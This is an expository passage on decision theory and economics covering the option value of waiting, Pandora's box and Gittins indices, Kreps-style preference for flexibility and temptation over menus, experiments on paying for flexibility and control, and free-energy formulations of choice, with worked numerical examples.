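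The expected price is 100 dollars in every year, so the factory's expected revenue is worth 1,100 dollars today, and building now yields a profit of 300. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price rises. The factory is then worth 1,650 dollars and the profit is 850. The price rises with probability one half, so the expected profit from waiting, discounted by a year, is 386 dollars. This is 86 dollars more than the profit from building now, so the firm should wait. That difference is the Dixit–Pindyck value.

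The firm's position is like holding a call option, a financial option to buy. Building the factory uses up that option, so Pindyck counts the 386 dollars as part of the cost of building now. This brings the full cost to 1,186 dollars, more than the factory is worth. The usual rule taught in business schools, to invest whenever a project is worth more than it costs, ignores the value of the option.

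Insurance against a fall in the price wouldn't change the decision. Pindyck supposes that the firm can sell future widgets in advance at the expected price of 100 dollars. That would remove the risk from building now but leave the profit at 300 dollars. Waiting is better because, unlike a hedge, it lets the firm avoid building a factory that isn't worth its cost.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that an investor should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. Delaying the factory loses the first widget, worth 100 dollars, but saves about 73 dollars in interest, so it costs about 27 dollars. If the price falls, a factory that cost 800 dollars will be worth only 550. That loss has a present value of about 227 dollars and a probability of one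 half, so avoiding it is worth about 114 dollars. The benefit of waiting again exceeds its cost by about 86 dollars.

Economists call this the bad news principle because good news doesn't affect the comparison. If the higher price were 250 dollars instead of 150, building now would be worth 800 dollars and waiting 886. The project would look far more profitable, but the firm would still gain 86 dollars by waiting. Bernanke shows that the principle holds for investors who like risk as well as for those who avoid it.

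More uncertainty can make an opportunity more valuable while discouraging the firm from taking it. If next year's price were either 190 or 10 dollars, building now would still be worth 300 dollars, but waiting would be worth about 586. Pindyck suggests that this effect explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Falling oil prices alone could explain the lower spending, but not the higher price of leases.

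Waiting isn't always better. With the original prices, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than about 642 dollars, or if the chance of a price rise is above 88 per cent. It may also have to act quickly if a competitor could take the market or a patent is about to expire.

### When only acting brings the news

The widget price will change whether or not the firm builds. In other projects, the firm learns something only by starting. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) describes a project whose first phase costs 1 and has an even chance of completing it. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing 4. The finished project pays 2.8, but its expected cost is 3, so it looks like a loss.

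But the firm can pay for the first phase and abandon the project if the second turns out to be necessary. That plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.4, so the firm should start. It would learn nothing by waiting, and it benefits from its option to stop by starting early.

Pindyck contrasts this with a project whose cost depends on outside prices. It pays 3.2 and costs 3 today, but next period it will cost either 2 or 4. If the interest rate is zero, investing now is worth 0.2, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls is worth 0.6. Uncertainty favours delay in this project and an early start in the other, so a firm needs to know where the information will come from before it decides whether to wait.

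### Which box to open first

If there are several things to investigate and each costs something, the agent also has to decide where to start. Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem is a simple model of this. An agent faces closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and known odds for the prize inside. It can open as many as it likes, one at a time, but keeps only one prize. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example in which the agent has already found a prize of 10 and two boxes are still closed:

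- Box 1 costs 1 to open and contains 14 or 0, with equal chances.
- Box 2 costs 1 to open and contains 18 with probability 1/5, and 0 otherwise.

The prize of 10 is a retained option, so the agent can open a box and still take the 10 if the box is empty. Opening only box 1 is then worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 11 on average, and opening only box 2 is worth 10.6. Both are better than stopping with 10, even though the boxes on their own are worth only 6 and 2.6 on average after the opening cost. Box 1 seems the natural place to start.

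In fact the agent should start with box 2. Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value $g$, the sure prize that would make the agent indifferent between stopping and opening the box. If $v$ is the unknown prize and $c$ the opening cost, $g$ solves

$$E\bigl[\max(v-g,\,0)\bigr] = c.$$

The left side is the average improvement over a sure prize of $g$. For box 1, the equation is 0.5 × (14 − $g$) = 1, so $g$ = 12. For box 2, it is 0.2 × (18 − $g$) = 1, so $g$ = 13. The agent opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops once it has a prize at least as high as the reservation value of every unopened box.

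Starting with box 2 is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1 and opening box 2 only if box 1 is empty. An agent that starts with box 1 stops if it finds the 14 and so often misses the 18. Starting with box 2 raises the average prize by 0.4, from 12.8 to 13.2, and raises average opening costs by only 0.3, from 1.5 to 1.8.

Reservation values depend only on the good prizes. Replacing the zeros with −100 would leave the reservation values at 12 and 13, because the agent doesn't have to keep what it finds. As with the bad news principle, only news that would change the decision matters. That means bad news for a firm about to build, but good news for an agent about to stop searching.

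The Gittins index extends this idea to processes whose value becomes clearer over many steps. Suppose an agent can either continue a process or take a fixed payoff, which remains available at every later step. The agent should continue if the payoff is small and take it if it is large. The index is the payoff at which the two choices are equally good, so it expresses the value of an uncertain process as a single sure amount.

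Scully and Terenin state the main theorem for an agent that advances one of several independent processes at a time while the others stay as they are. A policy is optimal exactly when it always advances a process with the highest index. The agent can therefore evaluate each process separately, without working through every combination of their states. The theorem can fail if the processes are correlated, or if the agent can take a box without opening it. Scully and Terenin describe several such problems where the index still performs well, though not optimally.

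### When chance picks the goal last

Sometimes the agent can't learn which goal matters until it is too late to act. In *Hedging bets in Markov decision processes*, Alur, Faella and colleagues give the example of an investor who funds several companies racing to develop a malaria vaccine. Only the winner patents it, and the investor's reward depends only on how much went to that company. They model such problems as MDPs with alternative objectives. The process keeps a running total for each goal, and when it ends, chance decides which total counts.

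Dividing effort between goals doesn't automatically raise the expected reward. An agent that could put half its stake on A and half on B would get 5 in either state, which removes the risk but leaves the average unchanged. Hedging can raise the average when the agent's actions also influence which goal will count.

The simplest example in the paper has two running costs, which we can think of as bills that start at zero. In each round, the agent picks a bill, and it is equally likely that the process ends and the agent pays that bill, or that the bill goes up by 1 and there is another round. An agent that always picks the same bill pays 1 on average. An agent that alternates pays 1/3 on average, which is the lowest possible. Each round has the same one-half chance of ending the process under both policies, but when the agent alternates, each bill has grown in only about half of the earlier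 rounds.

The best action here depends on the size of the bills, so the state has to include their totals. These can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many states. With two goals, the problem is easier because only the difference between the totals matters. For the general case, Alur and colleagues give a method that gets as close to the optimal value as the user wants, but they leave open whether any algorithm can find the exact solution.

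Keeping several goals within reach is not always right either. An investor in vaccine companies should spread the money if funding one company spurs its rivals to improve their research, but should put everything into the best company if funding one discourages the others.

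## Why agents may prefer larger or smaller menus

Someone who must choose today what a caterer will serve in several months may not know what they will feel like eating then. Learning later about one's own tastes can make it worth keeping a choice open, just as learning about the world can. An outside observer sees only which menus a person picks, not the tastes the person might have or how likely each one is. But in 1979 the economist David Kreps proved that if a person's ranking of menus satisfies two simple axioms, an observer can reconstruct from it a set of possible future tastes.

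### Kreps's theorem

Write $x \succeq y$ if the agent likes menu $x$ at least as much as menu $y$, $x \succ y$ if it likes $x$ more, and $x \sim y$ if it is indifferent. Kreps starts from a complete and transitive ranking of the menus that one can make from a finite list of items, and adds two axioms:

1. If $x \subseteq y$, then $y \succeq x$. Adding items to a menu never makes it worse.
2. If $x \sim x \cup y$, then $x \cup z \sim x \cup y \cup z$ for every menu $z$. If the items in $y$ add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after other items have joined it.

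A ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when there are a set $S$ of subjective states and a utility $U(b,s)$ for each item $b$ in each state $s$, such that the agent ranks menus by

$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s).$$

A subjective state is a taste the agent might turn out to have. The agent picks a menu, discovers its taste, and then takes the best item. Dividing the sum by the number of states doesn't change the ranking, so we can also read $V$ as an average over equally likely tastes.

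Suppose a diner will turn out to be either hungry or not very hungry, and values three dishes like this:

| Dish | Hungry | Not very hungry | Value if it is the only dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Fish | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Pasta | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The menu {chicken, fish} is worth 6 + 4 = 10, more than either dish alone. A diner who knew their future taste would value the pair no more than the better dish, so a diner who strictly prefers the pair must be uncertain about that taste.

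Pasta is the best dish to commit to, but it adds nothing to the menu of chicken and fish, because one of those two is better in each state. By the second axiom, pasta would also add nothing if the caterer offered steak as well, since a dish that is never the best on a menu can't become the best when more dishes are added.

Kreps's theorem shows that an agent who satisfies his axioms chooses menus as if it listed its future moods. The axioms include neither states nor probabilities, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone consciously makes such a list. Dekel and colleagues extend the theorem and take no position on whether the agent really foresees the tastes in the formula.

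### Putting lotteries on the menu

The same ranking of menus can fit very different sets of tastes. Dekel and colleagues give the example of an agent who has three items to choose from and always prefers the longer menu. If the items are our three dishes, both of these accounts fit:

| Dish | First account: three tastes | Second account: three tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
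| Fish | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Pasta | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

In both accounts, any two dishes are worth 5 and all three are worth 6. A single dish is worth 4 in the first account and 3 in the second, but that doesn't affect the ranking. Yet the two accounts have no taste in common, because the diner is always indifferent between two of the dishes in the first account and never in the second.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by allowing lotteries as menu items. Suppose a menu offers two items: chicken, or a dish that the kitchen picks by tossing a coin between fish and pasta. Adding a third item, a coin toss between chicken and fish, leaves the menu's value at 5 in the first account but raises it from 4.5 to 5 in the second. The value rises because the new item is worth 1.5 under the second taste, where the other two items are worth only 1. An observer can tell the accounts apart by checking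 whether the diner cares about the extra item.

If an agent has finitely many possible later tastes, and each follows expected utility, the agent's preferences over menus of lotteries uniquely determine the set of tastes. An observer can then compare the tastes of two agents. If agent A gains from extra items whenever agent B does, A must have every taste that makes B want flexibility, and possibly others.

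The crucial condition is the indifference to randomising mentioned earlier. The convex hull of a menu $x$, written $\operatorname{conv}(x)$, is the menu plus every mixture of its items. Dekel and colleagues assume that $x \sim \operatorname{conv}(x)$. Under expected utility, a mixture never beats its best ingredient, so for each taste

$$\max_{p \in \operatorname{conv}(x)} U(p,s) = \max_{p \in x} U(p,s).$$

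Adding mixtures of a menu's options leaves the menu's value unchanged, whatever the agent's tastes turn out to be. This does not hold for people who enjoy randomising or who use it to hedge against unknown odds.

### What later choices add

The probabilities of the tastes are not unique, even when the tastes themselves are. The hungry diner's 6 and 2 could come from a one-half chance of utilities 12 and 4 or from a one-quarter chance of utilities 24 and 8, and every menu has the same value in both cases.

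Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, recover the probabilities by also looking at what the agent later picks. If the diner takes chicken from {chicken, fish} on a quarter of occasions, the chance of being hungry is one quarter. This works only if the tastes behind the choice of menu are the ones that later govern the choice of dish. Ahn and Sarver show that this is so when two conditions hold:

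- If adding an item $p$ makes a menu strictly better, the agent sometimes picks $p$ from the enlarged menu.
- If the agent sometimes picks $p$ from the enlarged menu, and not just to break a tie, then adding $p$ makes the menu strictly better.

A diner who sees no advantage in having salad on the menu but sometimes orders it violates the second condition, and has presumably failed to anticipate sometimes wanting it. The first condition implies that an option is worthless if the agent is certain never to use it. This may not hold for everyone, since some people might like having a choice for its own sake.

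### When the menu itself depends on chance

A lottery over menus differs from a menu of lotteries. In a lottery over menus, chance selects a menu and the agent then chooses from it. With a menu of lotteries, the agent chooses first and chance then determines the outcome. The earlier prizes a and c are worth 9 and 0, so a coin toss between the one-item menus {a} and {c} is worth 4.5. A menu that offers a, c and a coin toss between them is worth 9, because the agent can choose a.

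There is one menu of lotteries that should be as good as a given lottery over menus, namely the menu of all plans for it. If menu $A$ turns up with probability $\alpha$ and menu $B$ otherwise, this menu is

$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B = \{\alpha p + (1-\alpha)q : p \in A,\; q \in B\}.$$

In the example of the coin that offered either {a, c} or {b, c}, the four plans were worth 6 whether the agent planned ahead or waited. Dekel and colleagues justify this equivalence with two assumptions: the agent does not care when the coin lands, and its later tastes satisfy independence. Under these assumptions, someone who would choose a over c after heads also prefers a plan with a after heads to the same plan with c after heads.

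Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, drop the first assumption. They study agents who like the lottery over menus at least as much as the menu of plans, and sometimes more, even though both lead to the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities. They show that such an agent behaves as if, between learning the menu and choosing from it, it takes an action that the observer can't see. Such an action would give the agent a reason to learn the menu early.

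In their model, the value of a menu is

$$V(A) = \max_{\theta}\left[\sum_{\omega} \pi_\theta(\omega)\,\max_{p \in A} U_\theta(p,\omega) - c(\theta)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden action, $c(\theta)$ is its cost, and $\omega$ is a subjective state. The action can affect both the probabilities $\pi_\theta$ of the states and the utilities $U_\theta$. An agent who knows the menu can choose an action that suits it, while an agent who must plan for several menus must choose one action for all of them. Knowing the menu before acting is therefore valuable for the same reason that waiting is, but here the observer can't see the decision that the information improves.

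The hidden action may be ordinary. Someone who can neither save nor borrow might still want to know now about a promotion that is years away, because they may be deciding which furniture to buy or preparing themselves for disappointment.

Ergin and Sarver's main example is a student applying to two schools, a and b. She has priority at a, and a second student has priority at b. If the second student ranks a first, the first student can have whichever school she prefers. If the second student ranks b first, the first student gets a whatever she writes on the form. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. The school that suits the first student is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. She doesn't know which is which, and finding out reduces her payoff by 0.2.

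- If she learns which schools are open to her before ranking them, she investigates only when she has a choice. That is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when both schools are open and 0.5 when only a is, for an average of 0.65.
- If she must rank the schools first, investigating is worth 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, and guessing is worth 0.5.

The student gains 0.1 from the early news because it saves her an unnecessary investigation half the time. How a city should run its admissions depends on why students want early news. If they want time to buy a house near the school, holding the same admissions round sooner would help. If they want to avoid comparing schools they can't get into, an earlier round would change nothing, but telling them which schools are open to them before they submit a ranking would help.

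In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bid amounts to a plan to buy at any price below it. A bidder who finds such plans tiring would rather see the price before deciding whether to buy.

### Temptation

Kreps's first axiom fails for a dieter who would rather not have cake on the menu. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two economists who built a theory of temptation on menus of lotteries, replace that axiom with a different one. If $x \succeq y$, then

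$$x \succeq x \cup y \succeq y,$$

so the combined menu lies somewhere between the two. Adding items can now make a menu worse, but a combined menu can no longer beat both of its parts, as chicken and fish together did. Together with the usual axioms, including independence, the new axiom leads to the formula

$$W(x) = \max_{b \in x}\,[u(b) + v(b)] \;-\; \max_{b \in x} v(b).$$

The function $u$ gives an item's value to the agent when it is the only one available, and $v$ measures how tempting the item is. An agent who picks $b$ bears a self-control cost equal to the highest $v$ on the menu minus the $v$ of $b$.

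Suppose salad has $u = 5$ and $v = 0$, while cake has $u = 2$ and $v = 2$. A menu with only salad is worth 5 and a menu with only cake is worth 2. With both available, the dieter eats the salad, but resisting the cake lowers utility by 2, so the menu is worth 3. If cake had $v = 4$ instead, the dieter would give in, and the menu with both would be worth only 2.

In the first case, the dieter would give up as much as 2 in value to remove a cake they were never going to eat. In Strotz's model, by contrast, the later self has different tastes, and a menu's value depends only on the dish that self will choose. The menu of salad and cake is worth 5 if the later self will choose salad and 2 if it will choose cake. The dieter's preference also breaks the link that Ahn and Sarver draw between menus and choices, because two menus that lead to the same meal can have different values.

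Temptation fits into Dekel and colleagues' framework if some tastes count negatively. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, $u + v$ enters with a plus sign and $v$ with a minus sign, and the agent wants flexibility to satisfy the first and commitment to avoid the second. Dekel and colleagues allow any number of tastes of both kinds, which is useful when people don't know what will tempt them. For example, someone might crave either something sweet or something salty. One menu offers a healthy snack and chocolate, and another offers the healthy snack and crisps. The combined menu can be worse than either one because it contains a temptation for each craving, but Gul and Pesendorfer's axiom rules out this ranking.

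### The effort of choosing

The effort of thinking can also count against a larger menu, but only if the agent can't avoid it. In Ergin and Sarver's school example, the student can choose whether to investigate. If investigating lowered her utility by 0.6 instead of 0.2, a student with both schools open would guess, and her menu would be worth 0.5, the same as a menu with only school a. If she had to investigate anyway, perhaps because her parents expected reasons, the larger menu would be worth only 0.4, and she would be better off with the smaller one. Because thinking is optional in their model, Ergin and Sarver can account for its effort and still keep Kreps's axiom that a larger menu is never worse.

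Salgado's experiment, described earlier, suggests that many people don't find it easy to ignore options, since those who gave up most of their 50 gambles could have kept them all and looked at only a few. Gallow's remark that it isn't irrational to want "to select from a curated list" is easier to defend, because a good curator leaves out the worse items. A curated list is therefore more informative than the full menu as well as shorter, and ignoring most of the full menu at random wouldn't give the same benefit.

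### Disagreeing with a later self

An agent that expects to choose badly later, by its present standards, has a reason to prefer a smaller menu now. Temptation can lead to such choices, and Ergin and Sarver mention anxiety as another cause. In some economic models, worrying about a risk matters more in the early stages than in the later ones, so the agent's ranking of lotteries changes as the date approaches. An agent that foresees this will want to commit to one lottery at the start.

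The disagreement can arise even if the agent's desires never change. Gallow shows this with a case called "Pay for Ignorance". An artificial agent named Sia wants only paperclips, and each additional one is as good as the last. There are two stages:

1. Sia either pays 90 paperclips or pays nothing.
2. Sia either pays 1 paperclip or pays nothing.

The day before, a predictor analysed Sia's program and forecast what it would do at stage 2. If the forecast was that Sia would pay the 1 paperclip, the predictor awarded it 100 in advance. The forecasts are never wrong, and Sia knows this. If Sia pays the 90 at stage 1, it doesn't find out what the forecast was. If it doesn't pay, the predictor tells it before stage 2. Because the forecast is always right, each plan has a definite result:

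| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Result in paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 90 | Pay 1 | 100 − 91 = 9 |
| Pay 90 | Pay nothing | −90 |
| Pay nothing | Pay 1 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| Pay nothing | Pay nothing | 0 |

The third plan is the best, but whether Sia can carry it out depends on how it will choose at stage 2. Gallow supposes that Sia follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If Sia doesn't know the forecast, it pays the 1 paperclip, because learning that it pays would mean learning that it had received the 100. If Sia already knows the forecast, it doesn't pay, because paying would give it no new information about the 100 and leave it 1 paperclip poorer.

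The two main theories of how to choose in stages disagree about what Sia should do first. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and takes them as given. A sophisticated Sia sees that if it keeps the 90, it will learn the forecast, refuse to pay the 1, and end up with nothing. It therefore pays 90 paperclips to avoid learning the forecast, and ends up with 9. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and follows it, even if another act later looks better. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, learns the forecast, pays the 1 anyway, and ends up with 99.

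The 90 paperclips look like a strong argument for resolute choice, but defenders of sophisticated choice can ask why an old plan should outweigh what the agent now knows. At stage 2, a resolute Sia knows that it has already received the 100 and that paying can only leave it with one paperclip fewer. Defenders of resolute choice can answer that what is rational at a later stage depends on the plan the agent has adopted. A resolute Sia that started at stage 2, knowing the forecast and having no earlier plan, would keep its paperclip. If Sia pays at neither stage, its mistake is at stage 1 on the sophisticated view and at stage 2 on the resolute view.

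Sia's problem is that it has too many options at stage 2. If it could remove the option of not paying, and the predictor took this into account, it would receive 99 paperclips. A sophisticated Sia should give up as many as 90 of them for this ability, since its next best plan yields 9. Gallow notes that an agent who can bind itself, as Ulysses did, behaves just like a resolute one. A resolute agent doesn't need a smaller menu to keep to its plan, but it might still want one if resisting temptation is unpleasant. For example, it might want the cake taken off the menu because refusing it would be painful, even though it is sure to refuse.

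The earlier result that free information never harms an agent who can ignore it doesn't apply to this case, because its proof assumes that the state of the world is independent of what the agent will do. Here the forecast tracks Sia's later choice, and learning the forecast changes that choice. Unless Sia is resolute, it also can't ignore the information. Gallow adds that one could make the same points about an agent who follows causal decision theory, the main rival of the evidential decision theory used here.

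### Do people pay for flexibility?

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested Kreps's idea with people who did small jobs online for pay. The job was to add pairs of three-digit numbers. There were three contracts:

- Low paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums.
- High paid 40 cents for 50 correct sums.
- Flex offered both targets, and the worker could stop at either.

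Each worker first worked under all three contracts, then made several choices between pairs of them, with small side payments attached. One of these choices determined the contract for a final round of work. Dean and McNeill counted a worker as strictly preferring a contract if the worker gave up at least a cent for it. Workers who know they will go for 50 sums have no reason to pay for Flex over High, and those who know they will stop at 20 have no reason to pay for it over Low. Only workers who are unsure how many sums they will do should pay for Flex over both.

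Of the 124 people whose answers passed basic checks, 35 per cent did so. Random answers would have produced 6 per cent, or 17 per cent if the rankings were random but consistent. When Dean and McNeill also varied the lower target between 5 and 20 sums, 48 per cent preferred Flex to both alternatives at least once. Six per cent preferred a smaller menu.

The checks excluded almost half of the original 239 participants, many of whom had turned down 50 cents in favour of a contract that could never pay that much. The exclusions don't explain the main result, since 43 per cent of the full group preferred Flex to both alternatives.

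How much work people did also matched their choice of contract, roughly as Ahn and Sarver's conditions require. When assigned a Flex contract, 37 per cent of those who would pay for Flex over High stopped at the lower target, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Of those who would pay for Flex over Low, 77 per cent reached the higher target, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Since each person worked under an assigned Flex contract only once, Dean and McNeill could test the conditions for groups but not for individuals.

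A second experiment added uncertainty about the higher target. The target was either 30 or 70 sums, and in some contracts a random draw decided which, after the worker had chosen the contract but before the work began. Among the 61 people who passed the checks, 41 per cent wanted flexibility when the target was random, compared with 23 per cent when it was known to be 30 and 16 per cent when it was known to be 70. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that uncertainty causes the demand for flexibility, though the sample is small.

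Workers who had been too slow to complete 50 sums in an earlier round were less likely to want flexibility than the rest (17 per cent against 39 per cent). This is evidence against the alternative explanation that workers wanted flexibility because they feared running out of time in the 15-minute rounds.

The low demand for commitment may be particular to this setting. People chose their contracts shortly before doing the work, so their preferences had little time to change. Dean and McNeill cite a field experiment with data-entry workers in India, by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan, that did find a demand for commitment. A desire for flexibility can also offset a desire for commitment, since a worker who fears being lazy tomorrow may also fear being ill, and so reject a strict contract.

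### Paying to be the one who decides

Paying for flexibility makes sense for someone who expects to use it. Other experiments test whether people pay for control that does not improve their outcomes. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked them how likely each person was to do so. Based on these estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions. The participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent, and on average gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets.

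Overconfidence can't easily explain this gap, because the comparison uses the participants' own estimates. Ordinary risk aversion can't easily explain it either. As Owens, Grossman and Fackler explain in the working paper of the same title (2012), every bet paid either 20 dollars or nothing, so the bet more likely to win was better for anyone who preferred more money to less. Someone who gave themselves a 50 per cent chance and their partner 60 per cent would win 2 dollars less on average by betting on themselves.

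People may simply have felt less sure of their estimates for the partner. To test this, the working paper compares sessions that differed in what participants knew. In some sessions they saw only the question, and in others they also saw the partner's own estimate. In the best-informed sessions they also saw the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the share of previous participants who had answered the question correctly. The extra information did little to reduce the preference for betting on oneself. But the most common pattern was to give up nothing for control, and some people would pay to avoid it.

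Betting on oneself differs from choosing from a menu because pride in one's own performance could play a part. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (June 2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp removed this factor by varying only who picks between two lotteries. They recruited 1,422 people online. One lottery was fixed, with a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600. The other gave even odds of 600 points or a larger prize. A computer adjusted the larger prize over ten choices to estimate the amount at which each person was indifferent between the two lotteries.

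Each person then faced the two equally good lotteries and decided, at a range of prices, whether to pick one themselves or let a stranger pick. The stranger received a fixed payment whatever happened. Under the earlier formula, $M - EU(L)$, the largest fee worth paying to keep the choice is zero, because both lotteries have the same utility. Even so, 53.8 per cent of participants would pay to choose, 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 per cent would pay to have the stranger choose.

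On average, people valued the right to choose at 5.0 per cent of the expected value at stake. Those who wanted it would pay 14 per cent of the lottery's expected value to keep it, and those who didn't would pay 9 per cent to give it up. Some people could have had a practical reason to choose for themselves if the computer had misjudged their points of indifference. But among the 49 per cent whose choices were highly consistent, the average was slightly higher, at 5.6 per cent, and Freundt and colleagues estimate that any remaining practical benefit was below 1 per cent. Ten points were worth less than a penny, so the percentages may not hold when the stakes are higher.

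These results put pressure on the premise that only outcomes matter. If choosing has a value $d$ of its own, the largest fee worth paying becomes

$$k^* = M + d - EU(L),$$

where $d$ is positive for about half of the participants and negative for about a quarter. For someone with a negative $d$, a lottery can be better than a menu with the same prizes, provided the prizes are nearly equal in value. For the earlier prizes of 9, 3 and 0, $d$ would have to be below −5.

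It isn't clear what $d$ measures. Freundt and colleagues point out that people who pay to have the stranger choose may like random outcomes, and that people who pay to choose for themselves may dislike them. In a further treatment, they replaced the stranger with a coin toss. The average amount people would pay to choose fell by half but remained above zero, and 46.7 per cent would still pay something. The value of choosing therefore seems to depend partly on who or what would otherwise choose.

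## How chance and choice differ in the calculation of value

Suppose the owner of the menu of three prizes lets a die pick every day. After 300 days, this owner and the owner of the machine will each have received every prize about 100 times and averaged a utility of about 4 a day. Nobody could tell from the frequencies who has the menu. But the menu's owner can stop using the die and take prize a every day, averaging 9, while the machine's owner will still average 4. The value of a decision tree depends on which probabilities the agent can change, as well as on what they are now.

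### Which probabilities the agent can change

In a Markov decision process that starts in state $s_0$, the probability of a whole history is a product of two kinds of factor:

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The agent sets every $\pi$ and none of the $P$s. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe choosing a policy as assigning probabilities to the branches at the agent's own nodes while those at the chance nodes stay fixed. With one action followed by one chance event, the agent solves

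$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\,u(a,s').$$

The inner sum gives each action's expected utility. The outer sum is also an average, but the agent picks the weights. It does best by putting all the weight on the action with the highest expected utility, so the average at a choice node becomes a maximum. Shifting one percentage point of weight from c to a would add 0.09 to the value of the menu or the machine, but only the menu's owner can make that shift.

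The agent can still respond to a chance event after it happens. In *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) state that the controls for a rocket's thrust may depend on the observed state but not on future noise. A pilot can correct for a gust that has just hit the rocket, but can't choose the next one.

The calculation doesn't depend on who physically makes the move. The node is still worth 9 if a friend with exactly the agent's preferences will pick from the menu, because the agent can count on getting a, but it is worth 0 if a rival who wants the agent to do badly will pick. Ortega and colleagues point out that a maximum can therefore stand for someone else's cooperative move. A node is a chance node when its probabilities stay the same whatever the agent values.

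### One formula for every node

Friends, rivals and dice are three cases of a single formula. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, study decision trees in which every node has reference probabilities $Q(x)$ for its branches and a number $\beta$ of its own. The value of the node is

$$V = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)},$$

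where $U(x)$ is the utility of branch $x$, including whatever follows it. When $\beta$ is large, the exponential of the highest utility swamps the others and $V$ approaches the maximum. When $\beta$ is close to 0, $V$ is roughly the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so in the limit only the mean is left. When $\beta$ is large and negative, the lowest utility dominates and $V$ approaches the minimum.

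Take a node with two branches, worth 0 and 10, and reference probabilities of one half each:

| $\beta$ | Value | If it is a choice node, the agent | If it is a chance node, the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 10 | always picks the 10 | counts only the best outcome |
| 1 | 9.3 | almost always picks the 10 | plans as if luck were strongly on its side |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | picks the 10 about 73% of the time | leans towards the good outcome |
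| 0 | 5 | picks at random, ignoring the utilities | takes the odds as given |
| −0.1 | 3.8 | picks the 0 about 73% of the time | leans towards the bad outcome |
| −∞ | 0 | always picks the 0 | counts only the worst outcome |

The certain equivalent that put a price on the prize machine earlier is the same formula, with $\beta = -r$.

The Bellman equation is the case where $\beta$ is infinite at the agent's nodes and 0 at the environment's. With these settings, leaving the umbrella at home in the umbrella tree is worth 7 and taking it is worth 6. If we keep the agent's $\beta$ infinite and the chance of rain at 30 per cent, but set the weather's $\beta$ to −0.1, leaving the umbrella is worth only about 5.8, so the walker takes it.

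### What β means

At a choice node, $\beta$ measures how thoroughly the agent can act on its preferences. The formula for $V$ is the solution to a problem in which the agent starts from habits $Q$ and pays to depart from them:

$$V = \max_{P}\;\Bigl[E_P[U] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,D(P\,\Vert\,Q)\Bigr] \qquad (\beta>0).$$

Here $E_P[U]$ is the average utility when the agent picks with probabilities $P$. The penalty $D(P\,\Vert\,Q) = E_P[\log P - \log Q]$ is the relative entropy, which is 0 when $P = Q$ and grows as the agent moves away from its habits. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best compromise for the even branch is to pick the 10 with probability 0.73. The average utility is then 7.3, and subtracting 1.1 for the departure from habit gives the 6.2 in the table.

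An agent could choose with these probabilities without calculating them. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure in which the agent draws an option from $Q$, accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U - U_{\max})}$, and draws again if it rejects it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent always accepts the option worth 10 and accepts the option worth 0 about 37 per cent of the time, so it needs about 1.5 draws on average. At $\beta = 1$, it almost never accepts the option worth 0 and needs about 2. A higher $\beta$ therefore requires more searching, which becomes a serious problem if there are a million options and few of them are good.

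Ortega and Braun also liken $\beta$ to the number of options an agent samples before keeping the best one. They prove that the difference between the two ways of choosing shrinks exponentially as that number grows. Since both end up at the best option, we can learn little from this result about agents that sample only a few.

At a chance node the agent has nothing to search for, and $\beta$ describes how much the agent distorts the odds before relying on them. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) interpret a positive $\beta$ as optimism or belief in a cooperative environment, and a negative $\beta$ as caution or distrust of the model.

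Distrust can explain a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One box holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people bet on the known box when there is a prize for drawing black, and most still do when the prize is for white. No single set of probabilities for the unknown mix makes the known box strictly better both times. Ortega and colleagues explain this pattern with a negative $\beta$ on the mix. Suppose winning is worth 1, each of the 101 mixes is worth its chance of winning, and we combine them with $\beta = -5$. The unknown box is then worth about 0.32 whichever colour wins, against 0.5 for the known one. The agent distrusts only the unknown odds, so the draw itself keeps a $\beta$ of 0.

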